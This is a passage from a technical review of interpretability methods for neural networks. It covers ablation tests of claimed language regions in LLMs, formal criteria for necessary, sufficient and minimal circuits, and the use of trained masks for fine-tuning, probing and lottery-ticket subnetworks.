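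Both damaged models had perplexities above 32,000 in all 11 languages for which the main comparison gives figures. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. Losing information could not by itself raise perplexity above that level. The damaged models gave high probability to wrong tokens, which points to spoofing on top of any deletion.

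A recovery experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the region stores linguistic knowledge. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of weights in the smaller model and then trained it on Chinese. When the zeroed weights could change, perplexity returned to normal after 2,000 samples, both in Chinese and in English, although the training text contained no English. So the remaining weights must have kept most of what the model knew about English. When the region stayed at zero, Chinese recovered after 200,000 samples, but English perplexity was still about 5,300. It was below 500 in the comparison models, which had also lost much of their English during the long training on Chinese. The region supplies something that the other weights cannot easily replace, but this could be a signal that all of the model's processing depends on, rather than linguistic knowledge.

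The second claim comes from a 2024 study by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, as described by Hanna and colleagues. They borrowed a method from brain imaging, where researchers find language areas by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of non-words. In language models, they picked the neurons whose activity differed most between the two and called them a language network. These neurons predicted human brain recordings better than random neurons did, and zeroing them harmed the models' performance.

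Hanna and colleagues think that outlier neurons could explain the damage. In many models, a few neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Storing those values less precisely can ruin performance, and zeroing them is a far bigger disturbance. A search for large differences in activity is also likely to select these neurons. For example, it would rank a neuron that goes from 100 on sentences to 95 on non-words above one that goes from 4 to 0, though the second distinguishes sentences much better. This bias depends on the score, because a statistical test that divides each difference by the neuron's own variability would not favour a neuron just for having large values.

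Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones cannot rule out outliers as the explanation, because a random set will contain few of them. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the method to mathematics and reasoning about other people's minds, and adds a comparison with the least active units, which are even less likely to include outliers. A better control would be neurons with equally large values but no preference for sentences.

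Zhang and colleagues had already run a partial check for outliers. Resetting one weight in the 13-billion-weight model raised perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000, and multiplying it by ten was also ruinous. They then removed whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, either allowing the two outlier dimensions to be removed or sparing them. Removing the top dimension gave a perplexity of 5,218 when outliers could be removed and 11 when they were spared. Removing three gave about 37,000 and 78. Removing ten made the model collapse even when the outliers were spared, so outliers account for most of the damage from small removals, but not all of it. The check still replaced the removed parts with zeros, and it could not address Hanna and colleagues' other complaint, that nobody had shown the damage to be selective for language.

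Their own study compares circuits and does not repeat either removal, so their outlier explanation remains an untested possibility. They used five formal tasks, which concern grammar, word forms and word meanings, and five functional tasks, such as recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box. In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance on a task, replacing everything outside it by counterfactual ablation. For example, the matched input for "The keys on the cabinet" was "The key on the cabinet".

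The formal circuits shared few connections, which counts against models having a single language region. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. The shared connections were largely between feed-forward layers at all depths.

Running one task's circuit on another task gave more evidence of a division between formal tasks and the others. A formal circuit typically recovered 11% of performance on another formal task, while the medians for mixed pairs were 1% and 5%. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all the formal tasks together. The division was clearer when the units were neurons or whole components instead of connections. Hanna and colleagues found signs of mechanisms shared across formal tasks, but no shared set of parts that would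 count as a language region.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested selectivity directly in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, they ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and measured accuracy on 45 others. Ablating neurons chosen on a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, and by less than 0.5% on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code, and physical or social reasoning.

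The main experiment used counterfactual ablation, which makes selectivity easier to find. When the model works on 86 + 15, the replacement values come from 86 + 16. The two sums have the same form, so the swap barely changes a neuron that handles grammar. The result shows that such neurons do not carry the difference between 15 and 16, but the model might still need them to read the sum. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, which are stronger tests. If zeroing the language neurons leaves arithmetic mostly intact, they can't be outliers on which the whole model depends. That does not confirm the two earlier claims, which rest on weights and neurons chosen by other methods.

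## Necessary, sufficient, specific and minimal sets of parts

A researcher can remove a set of units from a network or run the set on its own, and the two experiments often give conflicting results. Let N be the set of all units, S a subset of N, and N \ S the complement of S (all units outside S). Let v(S) be the network's score on a task when only the units in S stay on and the researcher substitutes a chosen replacement for the rest. Let θ be the score at which the network counts as having the capability.

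| Property of S | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | v(S) ≥ θ |
| Necessary | v(N \ S) < θ |
| Specific | Removing S lowers v, but u(N \ S) ≥ u(N) − ε for the score u on every other task tested |
| Minimal | S is sufficient, and no smaller set inside S is |

Here ε is a small tolerance. The whole network is both necessary and sufficient for everything it can do, so these properties help locate a capability only if the set is also small or specific. Removing the complement of S leaves S, so S is sufficient if and only if its complement is not necessary.

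### Two paths to one answer

Suppose a network has two paths, a and b, each with value 1 when on and 0 when ablated. An OR network outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and an AND network outputs ReLU(a + b − 1).

| Paths kept | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the OR network, either path is sufficient and neither is necessary, so ablating one path at a time makes both look unimportant. Running one path at a time has the same effect in the AND network, where both paths are necessary and neither is sufficient.

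The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines both experiments into one score per unit. It averages how much unit i adds to the score over all sets S of other units that might already be on. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the formula for n units:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

With two paths, S is either empty or the other path, and each case has a weight of 1/2. For path a, this gives

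OR: φ_a = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½,

AND: φ_a = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½.

Path b has the same values by symmetry. The score is 1/2 for every path in both networks, so it cannot distinguish two paths that duplicate each other from two that depend on each other. To tell them apart, one needs a score for the pair. The Shapley interaction index measures how much one unit's importance changes when the other is present, as *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) explains. For two paths it is

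I_ab = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅),

which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND. In larger networks, the index averages this difference over the sets of other units that might be on. A negative value indicates redundancy and a positive one complementarity, according to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on approximating these quantities. The 1,024 heads of Llama-7B form 523,776 pairs, and pairs still leave out interactions among three or more heads.

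It is easy to get the sign of an interaction wrong when the evidence comes from ablations. In the OR network, ablating either path does no damage and ablating both does damage of 1, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages. In the AND network, each single ablation does damage of 1 and so does ablating both, so the joint damage is smaller than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that when features (recurring patterns of activity) were ablated in groups of three, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. These counts alone do not support that conclusion, because an AND gate would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

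*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by intervening in two directions. Noising is ordinary ablation, while denoising starts from a run on a corrupted input and restores normal values. Noising one path at a time exposes AND gates but not OR gates, while denoising one path at a time exposes OR gates but not AND gates. Connections that matter under both interventions belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, where each path contributes its own share. If each of two paths supplies half the score, each path's Shapley value is again 1/2 and their interaction is zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, and notes that many published circuits fail strict versions of these tests.

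### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand the GPT-2 circuit that Li and Janson later re-tested. The task, indirect object identification, is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Here v is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. A circuit C has to meet three criteria:

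- Faithfulness: |v(N) − v(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |v(C \ K) − v(N \ K)| is small for every set K inside C.
- Minimality: for every unit c in C, there is a set K in the rest of C such that |v(C \ (K ∪ {c})) − v(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness is close to sufficiency, except that a circuit can also fail by outperforming the full model. When K is empty, completeness is the same as faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, completeness means that the complement does no better than a network with everything ablated, which is a form of necessity. Other choices of K test whether the circuit and the model still perform similarly after the same parts are removed from both.

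Wang and colleagues needed these extra tests because GPT-2 contains something like an OR gate. When they ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated, a kind of self-repair. The minimality test also allows for backups, because removing K can take away one redundant path before the other's contribution is measured.

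Their circuit has 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads and reaches 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and some of the heads that work against the right name, was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but removing random subsets of heads showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed those tests, but a greedy search found sets K for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference, so by this standard it is incomplete too. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference.

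Nobody can check every subset K in a circuit of this size, and Yu and colleagues consider random samples of subsets unreliable. They check only how badly the complement performs.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four degrees of minimality. Its example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units with outputs x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. XOR, written ⊕, is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs by XOR, which always gives x₂.

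| Degree | Condition on a sufficient set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | Units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient set has fewer units | Unit 1 |

Units 2 and 3 cancel each other out. Removing only one of them makes the answer wrong, because the other is no longer cancelled, so both look indispensable. But when both are removed, unit 1 gives the right answer alone. This could not happen if adding units never lowered the score, and every locally minimal set would then be subset-minimal. Greedy search guarantees only local minimality, even if it continues until every remaining unit is critical.

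### From definitions to a loss

A mask trained only to preserve performance will find a sufficient set that need not be necessary. To get both, researchers add a term for each property:

L = L_suff + L_nec + L_spec + λ × density.

Yu and colleagues use versions of all these terms except L_spec. Their sufficiency loss is the negative log of the probability the subnetwork gives to the full model's answer. Their necessity loss is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the possible answers and the complement's prediction. With two possible answers, this loss is 0.69 if the complement gives each a probability of 0.5, and 2.31 if it gives one of them 0.99, whether that answer is right or wrong. Penalizing confident wrong answers makes sense because a complement that is always wrong can still tell the two answers apart.

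In the OR network, the sufficiency loss with a small density penalty keeps one path, while the necessity loss requires both. In the AND network, the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues generalize this to circuits made of their three gates. The smallest set with optimal faithfulness contains one connection from each OR gate and every connection from the other gates. The smallest set with optimal completeness, measured on the complement, contains one connection from each AND gate and every connection from the other gates.

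A mask trained with both losses combined can still omit a relevant part. Suppose a network succeeds if a is on, or if b and c are both on. The set {a, b} is sufficient because it contains a, and it is necessary because the network fails with only c on. No smaller set is both, so training can select {a, b} and omit c. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect the omission. After removing K = {a} from both, the full network still succeeds through b and c, but the proposed circuit has only b left and fails.

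### Controls

Removing enough units breaks any network. To show that the damage depends on which units are removed, researchers compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size. If the chosen set were also random, it would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than all 19 others. The random sets should also match the chosen set's distribution across layers and its typical activity, because removing a few outlier neurons can do disproportionate damage.

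Random sets are a weaker control for sufficiency, because a small random set seldom contains a complete route from input to output. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained an agent to remove connections from GPT-2, which has roughly 32,000 connections at the level of heads and feed-forward layers. The agent found circuits of 480 to 1,175 connections for seven behaviours it had not been trained on. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on all seven, and ablating the agent's circuits from the full model brought every behaviour close to zero. Khadka calls the comparison with random circuits a test of specificity, but it does not measure harm to other behaviours.

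Testing whether a set of parts is specific to one task requires comparison tasks that are about as easy to disrupt as the target. If the model could do a comparison task with half its units, almost any removal will leave that task intact. Researchers can guard against this by finding a second set whose removal harms the comparison task but not the target. The two results together are called a double dissociation.

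A mask has so many adjustable scores that it can also fit chance features of its training examples, so every claim should be tested on held-out inputs. If the loss was also designed to preserve performance on the other tasks, those tasks need held-out inputs too, because the mask may preserve performance only on the examples used in the search.

### Weights that particular facts depend on

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for weights whose removal makes GPT-2 lose one small group of facts, such as that a house is a building, and little else. They learned Gumbel-sigmoid masks over the upper half of the model's layers. The loss pushed the remaining network's prediction of the word completing each target fact towards a uniform distribution, and penalized changes to its predictions on other facts and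 on ordinary text. No term in the loss required the removed weights to express the facts on their own, so the results concern necessity and specificity, not sufficiency.

The table gives average changes in the smallest GPT-2's perplexity for seven groups of 11 to 19 facts. The percentages are shares of the units that the mask could remove.

| Removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
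|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned set, 1.4% of weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random set, 1.4% of weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned set, 4.7% of neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random set, 4.7% of neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The learned weights pass both controls, and their results also held on 20 wordings that the search had not used. The learned neurons do not pass both controls, because removing them harmed other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that single neurons serve several facts at once and that weights may separate those facts better.

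The penalties in the loss produced the specificity. In a smaller comparison on three groups, dropping the penalty for changes to other facts raised perplexity on those facts by about 1,700, compared with 1.6 for the full loss. The starting perplexities suggest that GPT-2 had barely learned many of the target facts. On average, the intact model ranked the right word about 45th, so it would fail most tests that count only its top answer.

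Repeating the search with a different random seed produced a weight mask that overlapped with the first by only 3–4%. Removing the weights selected by three seeds' masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for one mask, and raised perplexity on other facts by 45. Two sets with no overlap can both be necessary, but if adding units never harms performance, neither is then sufficient, because the network fails when one set is removed and the other remains. These masks are better understood as different sets of weights whose removal disrupts the same knowledge than as complete stores of it.

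### One fact in several tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, adapted the method to test whether a model uses the same units for a fact in different tasks. For example, a model might have to name France's capital, pick it from four options, or judge whether a statement about it is true. They studied five kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They masked heads and feed-forward neurons in OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B for all five kinds, and in Gemma-2-27B for two.

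Each mask targeted one fact in one task. The necessity loss pushed the probability of the right answer down to chance, which is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for questions with four options and 0.5 for those with two. On tasks with options, an extra term raised the probability of the wrong options, so that the model would change its answer instead of losing the ability to do the task. The specificity loss protected other facts in the same task and the same fact in other tasks.

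To test sufficiency, they replaced "France" in the prompt with a meaningless placeholder, then restored the chosen units to their values from the original prompt. The reconstruction rate is the share of lost accuracy that this recovers:

(accuracy after restoring − accuracy with placeholder) / (original accuracy − accuracy with placeholder).

This is a weaker condition than v(S) ≥ θ, because the rest of the model keeps running and can still process the question. The units only have to supply what the placeholder removed.

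For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask's units lowered accuracy on the mask's own fact and task by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on other facts in that task, and on the same fact in other tasks, fell by at most 8%. Restoring the units recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the mask's own fact and task fell by 10–93%, other scores changed by at most 2%, and restoring the units recovered 49–100% of the loss. The other models and facts showed the same pattern.

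Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on two held-out wordings per task and on a held-out quarter of the other facts. In the main experiment, masks for the same fact could not share units. When the researchers removed this restriction, neuron masks for different tasks still overlapped by only about 5%, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

Success varied by task. The entanglement score averages three quantities: one minus the drop on the target, the change on other facts, and the change on other tasks. A perfect mask scores 0, and a mask that does nothing scores only 1/3. The average was 0.11 for tasks where the model produces the answer and 0.21 for tasks where it chooses or judges one. True-or-false questions averaged 0.25, the same score as a hypothetical mask that has no side effects but removes only a quarter of the above-chance accuracy on the target.

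Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode a fact separately for different tasks, at least in part, instead of looking it up in a single store. They argue that a shared store with a separate reading mechanism for each task would not explain the results, because damaging the store should harm the fact in every task, and damaging a reading mechanism should harm every fact in its task. In a supporting experiment without masks, they followed OLMo-3-7B through training and checked whether a fact it could already retrieve in one task was also available in another task it had learned to do. The fact was unavailable in the second task in 47.9% of 1,031 cases.

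The sets are necessary mainly when the model answers directly. When Gemma-2-9B had to name a landmark's country, removing a task's units lowered accuracy by 20–72% if it answered directly, but by only 12–30% if it reasoned in writing first. Removing units found for other tasks lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first, which suggests that reasoning uses those units too.

The study does not establish how many such sets exist within a single task, which is the main gap in its argument. Elhelo and colleagues propose repeating the search within a task while excluding the units already found. If this found more sets that were necessary, sufficient and specific, the lack of overlap between tasks would be much weaker evidence for separate encodings. Bayazit and colleagues' results are mixed. Their weight masks for the same facts barely overlapped across random seeds, but their neuron masks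 overlapped by 34–44%, far more than the 5% between tasks, though in a much smaller and older model.

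## Masking as an alternative to fine-tuning and to probing

Researchers can also train a mask to make a frozen network do a task it has never learned. This can replace fine-tuning as a way to adapt one network to many tasks. Researchers also use trained masks as probes, to test what a network has already learned. If training the mask teaches the network something new, the mask is still useful for adaptation, but it is no longer a reliable test of what the network had already learned.

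### One network and a mask for each task

In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) started from networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. For each new task, they trained a final layer for the new classes and a thresholded mask that started with every weight switched on. The mask stores one bit per weight, and a weight normally takes up 32 bits, so each task adds about 3% to the storage. Removing the mask restores the original network exactly, whereas fine-tuning on a new task tends to damage performance on old ones.

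A masked version of VGG-16, an older image network, misidentified 21.0% of birds from 200 species, compared with 21.3% for a separately fine-tuned copy and 36.5% for the original network with only a new final layer. For makes of car, the error rates were 11.9%, 12.5% and 54.7% respectively. One network with five masks took up 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six full networks. Masks did less well on deeper networks. When ResNet-50 had to identify the painter of a picture, the masked version was wrong 28.7% of the time and the fine-tuned version 24.4%. The share of weights that masks removed from VGG-16 ranged from 4.5% for flowers to 34% for painters.

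Zhao and colleagues applied the method to language models. They masked BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on eleven tasks, which included tagging parts of speech, finding names, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Mallya and colleagues had trained the final layer in the ordinary way, but Zhao and colleagues gave it random weights and masked those too, so training changed no weights. Each mask initially turned off 5% of the weights, within the 3–10% range that worked best in their trials.

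| Model | Fine-tuned, average score | Masked, average score | Tasks on which masking was behind | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.3 | 86.3 | 7 of 11 | 0.7 |
| RoBERTa | 88.7 | 87.2 | 11 of 11 | 9.0 |
| DistilBERT | 83.9 | 83.7 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

The averages are rough because they mix accuracy with two other measures. Zhao and colleagues call masking and fine-tuning comparable, which is fair for BERT and DistilBERT. On RoBERTa, masking scored lower than fine-tuning on every task, though usually by less than two points. The nine-point gap was on the smallest dataset, which has 2,500 training examples, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that its size was part of the reason.

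BERT takes up 438 MB, and each mask adds about 9 MB, or 2%. This would be closer to 3% if the mask also covered the embeddings and the two lowest layers. An ensemble of four fine-tuned copies needed 1,752 MB, while four masks sharing one copy of BERT needed 474 MB. The masked models run no faster than the original because most of their weights are still in use.

They also tested whether masking and fine-tuning lead to similar solutions. If W₀ holds the fine-tuned weights and W₁ the masked ones, then

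W(γ) = W₀ + γ(W₁ − W₀)

moves from one to the other in a straight line as γ goes from 0 to 1. On the two tasks they tried, accuracy was nearly constant along the whole line. On the line from the pretrained weights to either solution it was not, so the flat path is more than a sign that any weights near BERT's would do. The two solutions also failed in the same places. Models adapted to film reviews did about equally well on a second set of reviews (84.8% masked, 85.3% fine-tuned), and both did worse on tweets than always guessing the commonest answer.

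These similarities make sense if masking is viewed as a restricted kind of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can add any number to a weight w, while masking can add only 0 or −w. With tens of millions of such choices, gradient descent evidently has enough freedom to reach the same region of good solutions.

### Masks beside low-rank adapters

Most people who want to adapt a large model cheaply now use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, calls it the most prevalent way of adding parameters for fine-tuning. As *Robust Federated Finetuning of Foundation Models via Alternating Minimization of LoRA* (2024) sets it out, LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d columns and computes with

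W = W₀ + αBA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. Training adjusts only A and B, while α scales their effect. The pair contains 2dr numbers in place of d². The last column below works out the storage for one matrix with d = 4,096 and r = 16.

| Stored for each task | Bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy, 16 bits per weight | 16d² | 268 million |
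| Binary mask | d² | 16.8 million |
| LoRA, 16 bits per number | 32dr | 2.1 million |
| LoRA, 1 bit per number | 2dr | 0.13 million |

A mask is therefore smaller than a 16-bit adapter only if r is above d/32, which is 128 here. Storing adapters with one bit per weight removes even this advantage. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses one-bit adapters to cut adapter storage by a factor of 13–16. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, these adapters scored 0.8–3.5 points higher on average than QLoRA, which pairs 16-bit adapters with a compressed model. On Llama 2, they were competitive with the best alternatives but did not always beat them.

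Accuracy is a better reason to use masks than storage is, though the results depend on the network. *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Taboada Warmerdam, Caron and Asano, 2024) compared masks with full fine-tuning on eight image datasets. Masks were more accurate on six of the eight with a vision transformer, but less accurate on all eight with a ResNet-50, by 14 points on one dataset of scenes.

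In work on language models, masking has become a step after fine-tuning. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion weights, then learned a binary mask on the same data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score for following instructions was 49.1 with LoRA, 59.6 with full fine-tuning and 65.6 with the mask added. Further fine-tuning without the mask lowered the full fine-tuning score to 57.5, and a random mask lowered it to 58.8. The gain on school mathematics was only half a point. Masking after fine-tuning saves no storage, because every task needs its own fine-tuned copy of the model as well as the mask.

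Later that year, much the same group applied masks directly to pretrained models that answer questions about images. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking both attention and feed-forward weights scored higher than LoRA on all six benchmarks for all four of its main models. But these masks hold fractions, so they rescale the weights rather than pick out a subnetwork. A fractional mask also takes up as much storage as a fine-tuned copy of the model. Training saves little memory, since every masked weight needs a score. On the smallest model it used 55 GB, compared with 61 GB for full fine-tuning. A binary version did nearly as well, but only at the right sparsity. On one benchmark, the smallest model scored 59.1 with 0.05% of its weights removed and 53.0 with 0.1% removed, compared with 57.8 for full fine-tuning.

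### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal representations. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's representation of it, BERT seems to encode parts of speech. But the probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it could score well without drawing on any knowledge of grammar in the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could simply learn to match the embedding of "walk" with the tag "verb".

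Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. Grammar is no help here, and a probe can succeed only by memorizing. Selectivity is the difference

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

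A probe that scored 95% on real tags and 90% on random ones would have a selectivity of only five points, so its 95% accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found simple linear probes more selective than multilayer ones with similar accuracy. But a linear probe misses information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

Cao and colleagues proposed to avoid this trade-off by removing parts of the model instead of adding a classifier. Their subnetwork probe learns a hard concrete mask over BERT's weight matrices, so that the masked network itself does the linguistic task. They tested it on tagging parts of speech, parsing (working out which word depends on which) and finding names of people, places and organizations. They compared it with a probe that has one hidden layer, whose two matrices contain 1,179,648 numbers in total, about 21 times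 as many as a mask with one number per neuron.

The subnetwork probe and the multilayer probe were compared at different sizes, measured by the number of bits needed to write each one down. The subnetwork probe was shrunk by making more weights share a mask digit, from one digit per weight down to one per matrix, or 72 in all. The multilayer probe was shrunk by narrowing its hidden layer. On BERT, the subnetwork probe was more accurate at every size, even if each number in the multilayer probe counted as a single bit. It was still good at tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, while the multilayer probe's accuracy had already dropped heavily when it was reduced to about 20,000 bits.

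The bit counts leave out the classification head that turns BERT's output into labels. Both probes have one, and Cao and colleagues trained it along with the mask. For part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition, the head is a linear layer with 768 weights per label, and for parsing it is more complex. Comparing against a head trained on unmasked BERT would show how much the 72 bits add, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

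### Scores on BERT with random weights

A good probe should fail on a network that has learned nothing, so Cao and colleagues repeated the search on two versions of BERT. One had its encoder (all the layers above the embeddings) reset to random weights, and the other had its embeddings reset as well. The masks in this comparison have one digit per neuron.

| Task and method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
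|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging: subnetwork probe | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Tagging: multilayer probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Tagging: fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing: subnetwork probe | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing: multilayer probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Parsing: fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names: subnetwork probe | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names: multilayer probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
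| Names: fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

Cao and colleagues say that on random models their subnetwork probe has much lower accuracy than the multilayer probe for parsing and named-entity recognition, and conclude that it is less able to learn a task on its own. Their results give little support to that claim. For parsing, the two probes score the same when only the encoder is reset and differ by three points when everything is reset. For tagging, the subnetwork probe does slightly better than the multilayer probe on random weights. The difference is large only for named-entity recognition with everything reset, where the subnetwork probe scores 30.8 and the multilayer probe scores 53.3.

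The results do support a weaker claim. A probe should be judged by how far its score on the trained model exceeds its score on a random one, and this margin is larger for the subnetwork probe in all six comparisons. For parsing with the encoder reset, it is 32.6 points, against 22.6 for the other probe. Most of the advantage comes from the subnetwork probe's higher scores on the trained BERT. This suggests that it is better at using what BERT has learned, but mostly no worse than the other probe at learning the task from scratch.

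The margins also differ greatly between tasks. Resetting the encoder lowers the subnetwork probe's tagging accuracy by only six points, because the intact embeddings still identify each word, and many words usually take the same tag wherever they appear. Resetting the embeddings too leaves accuracy at 71.5%, probably because even random embeddings give each word its own vector, from which the head can learn the tags of common words. The 93.4% accuracy in tagging is therefore much weaker evidence about BERT's encoder than the score of 86.9 in parsing.

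The positions of the remaining weights give separate evidence. Cao and colleagues tried four penalties and, for this test, used the highest one that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning. They then counted the surviving attention weights in each layer. In the pretrained BERT, the tagging masks kept more weights in the lowest layers, the parsing masks somewhat higher up, and the masks for recognizing names highest. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. With the encoder reset, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order came from BERT's training, not from the search or the tasks. A high share of surviving weights is only a rough guide to location, because nobody removed those layers to see whether the task would fail.

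Later researchers adapted the method to models that produce text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) leaves out the trained head, because a language model's own predictions can serve as the answers. The search can therefore store information only in the mask. The paper masks activations by moving them towards their values on a corrupted input. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) returns to masking weights to study how transformers handle new combinations of familiar parts.

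### Finding an ability or creating one

When a mask makes a network good at a task, it is more useful to ask how much of the success comes from training the weights and how much from training the mask than to ask whether the ability was already there. In one sense it must have been, because the subnetwork existed before anyone searched for it. But the same is true of every subnetwork of a random network, where nobody would say that training had put an ability in.

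A random network can perform a task if a mask selects which of its weights to keep. *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks* (2022) traces this discovery to research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks of a random network that can be trained alone to match the full one. Researchers then found that some subnetworks perform reasonably well without any weight training. In *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), a network with six convolutional layers of frozen random weights classified 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when a mask kept a quarter of those weights or fewer. Guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), a larger random network, a Wide ResNet-50, contains a subnetwork that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

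The same paper recounts a proof that any ReLU network of width n and depth l can be approximated by masking a random network that is twice as deep and wider by a factor of order log(nl). An example shows why so little extra width is enough. Suppose five parallel routes with random weights of 0.7, −0.4, 0.3, −0.9 and 0.2 carry the same signal to a neuron. Keeping the third and fifth routes gives a total weight of 0.5, keeping the first three gives 0.6, and keeping the third and fourth gives −0.6. Five routes can be combined in 32 ways, and each further route doubles that number, so adding a few routes makes the approximation much more precise.

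In such cases, searching for a mask is a way of training the network. *Double-Scoring* (2026) shows this by training the surviving weights after the search. With 90% of the weights removed, random networks with searched masks were already close to the accuracy they reached after this training. Networks with random masks started near chance and caught up only after their weights were trained.

For pretrained networks, the argument that masking finds a capability rather than creating it rests on how much better masks work on trained weights than on random ones. In an early comparison by Mallya and colleagues, a masked ResNet-50 identified the painter, out of 195, with 71% accuracy using weights trained on ImageNet, 69% using weights trained on a collection of scenes, and 35% using random weights. They also trained the final layer, which may account for part of the 35%. Pretraining had not involved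 telling painters apart in either case. The network had presumably learned to detect shapes, colours and textures, and the mask and final layer used these features to classify painters. A large margin over a random model therefore shows that the trained weights are useful for a task, but not that the network could already do it.

It is worth measuring how much better a mask search does on a trained network than on a randomly initialized one, because without a difference there is no evidence that the search found something the trained network had learned. Lepori and colleagues ran their search for modules on randomly initialized models for this reason.

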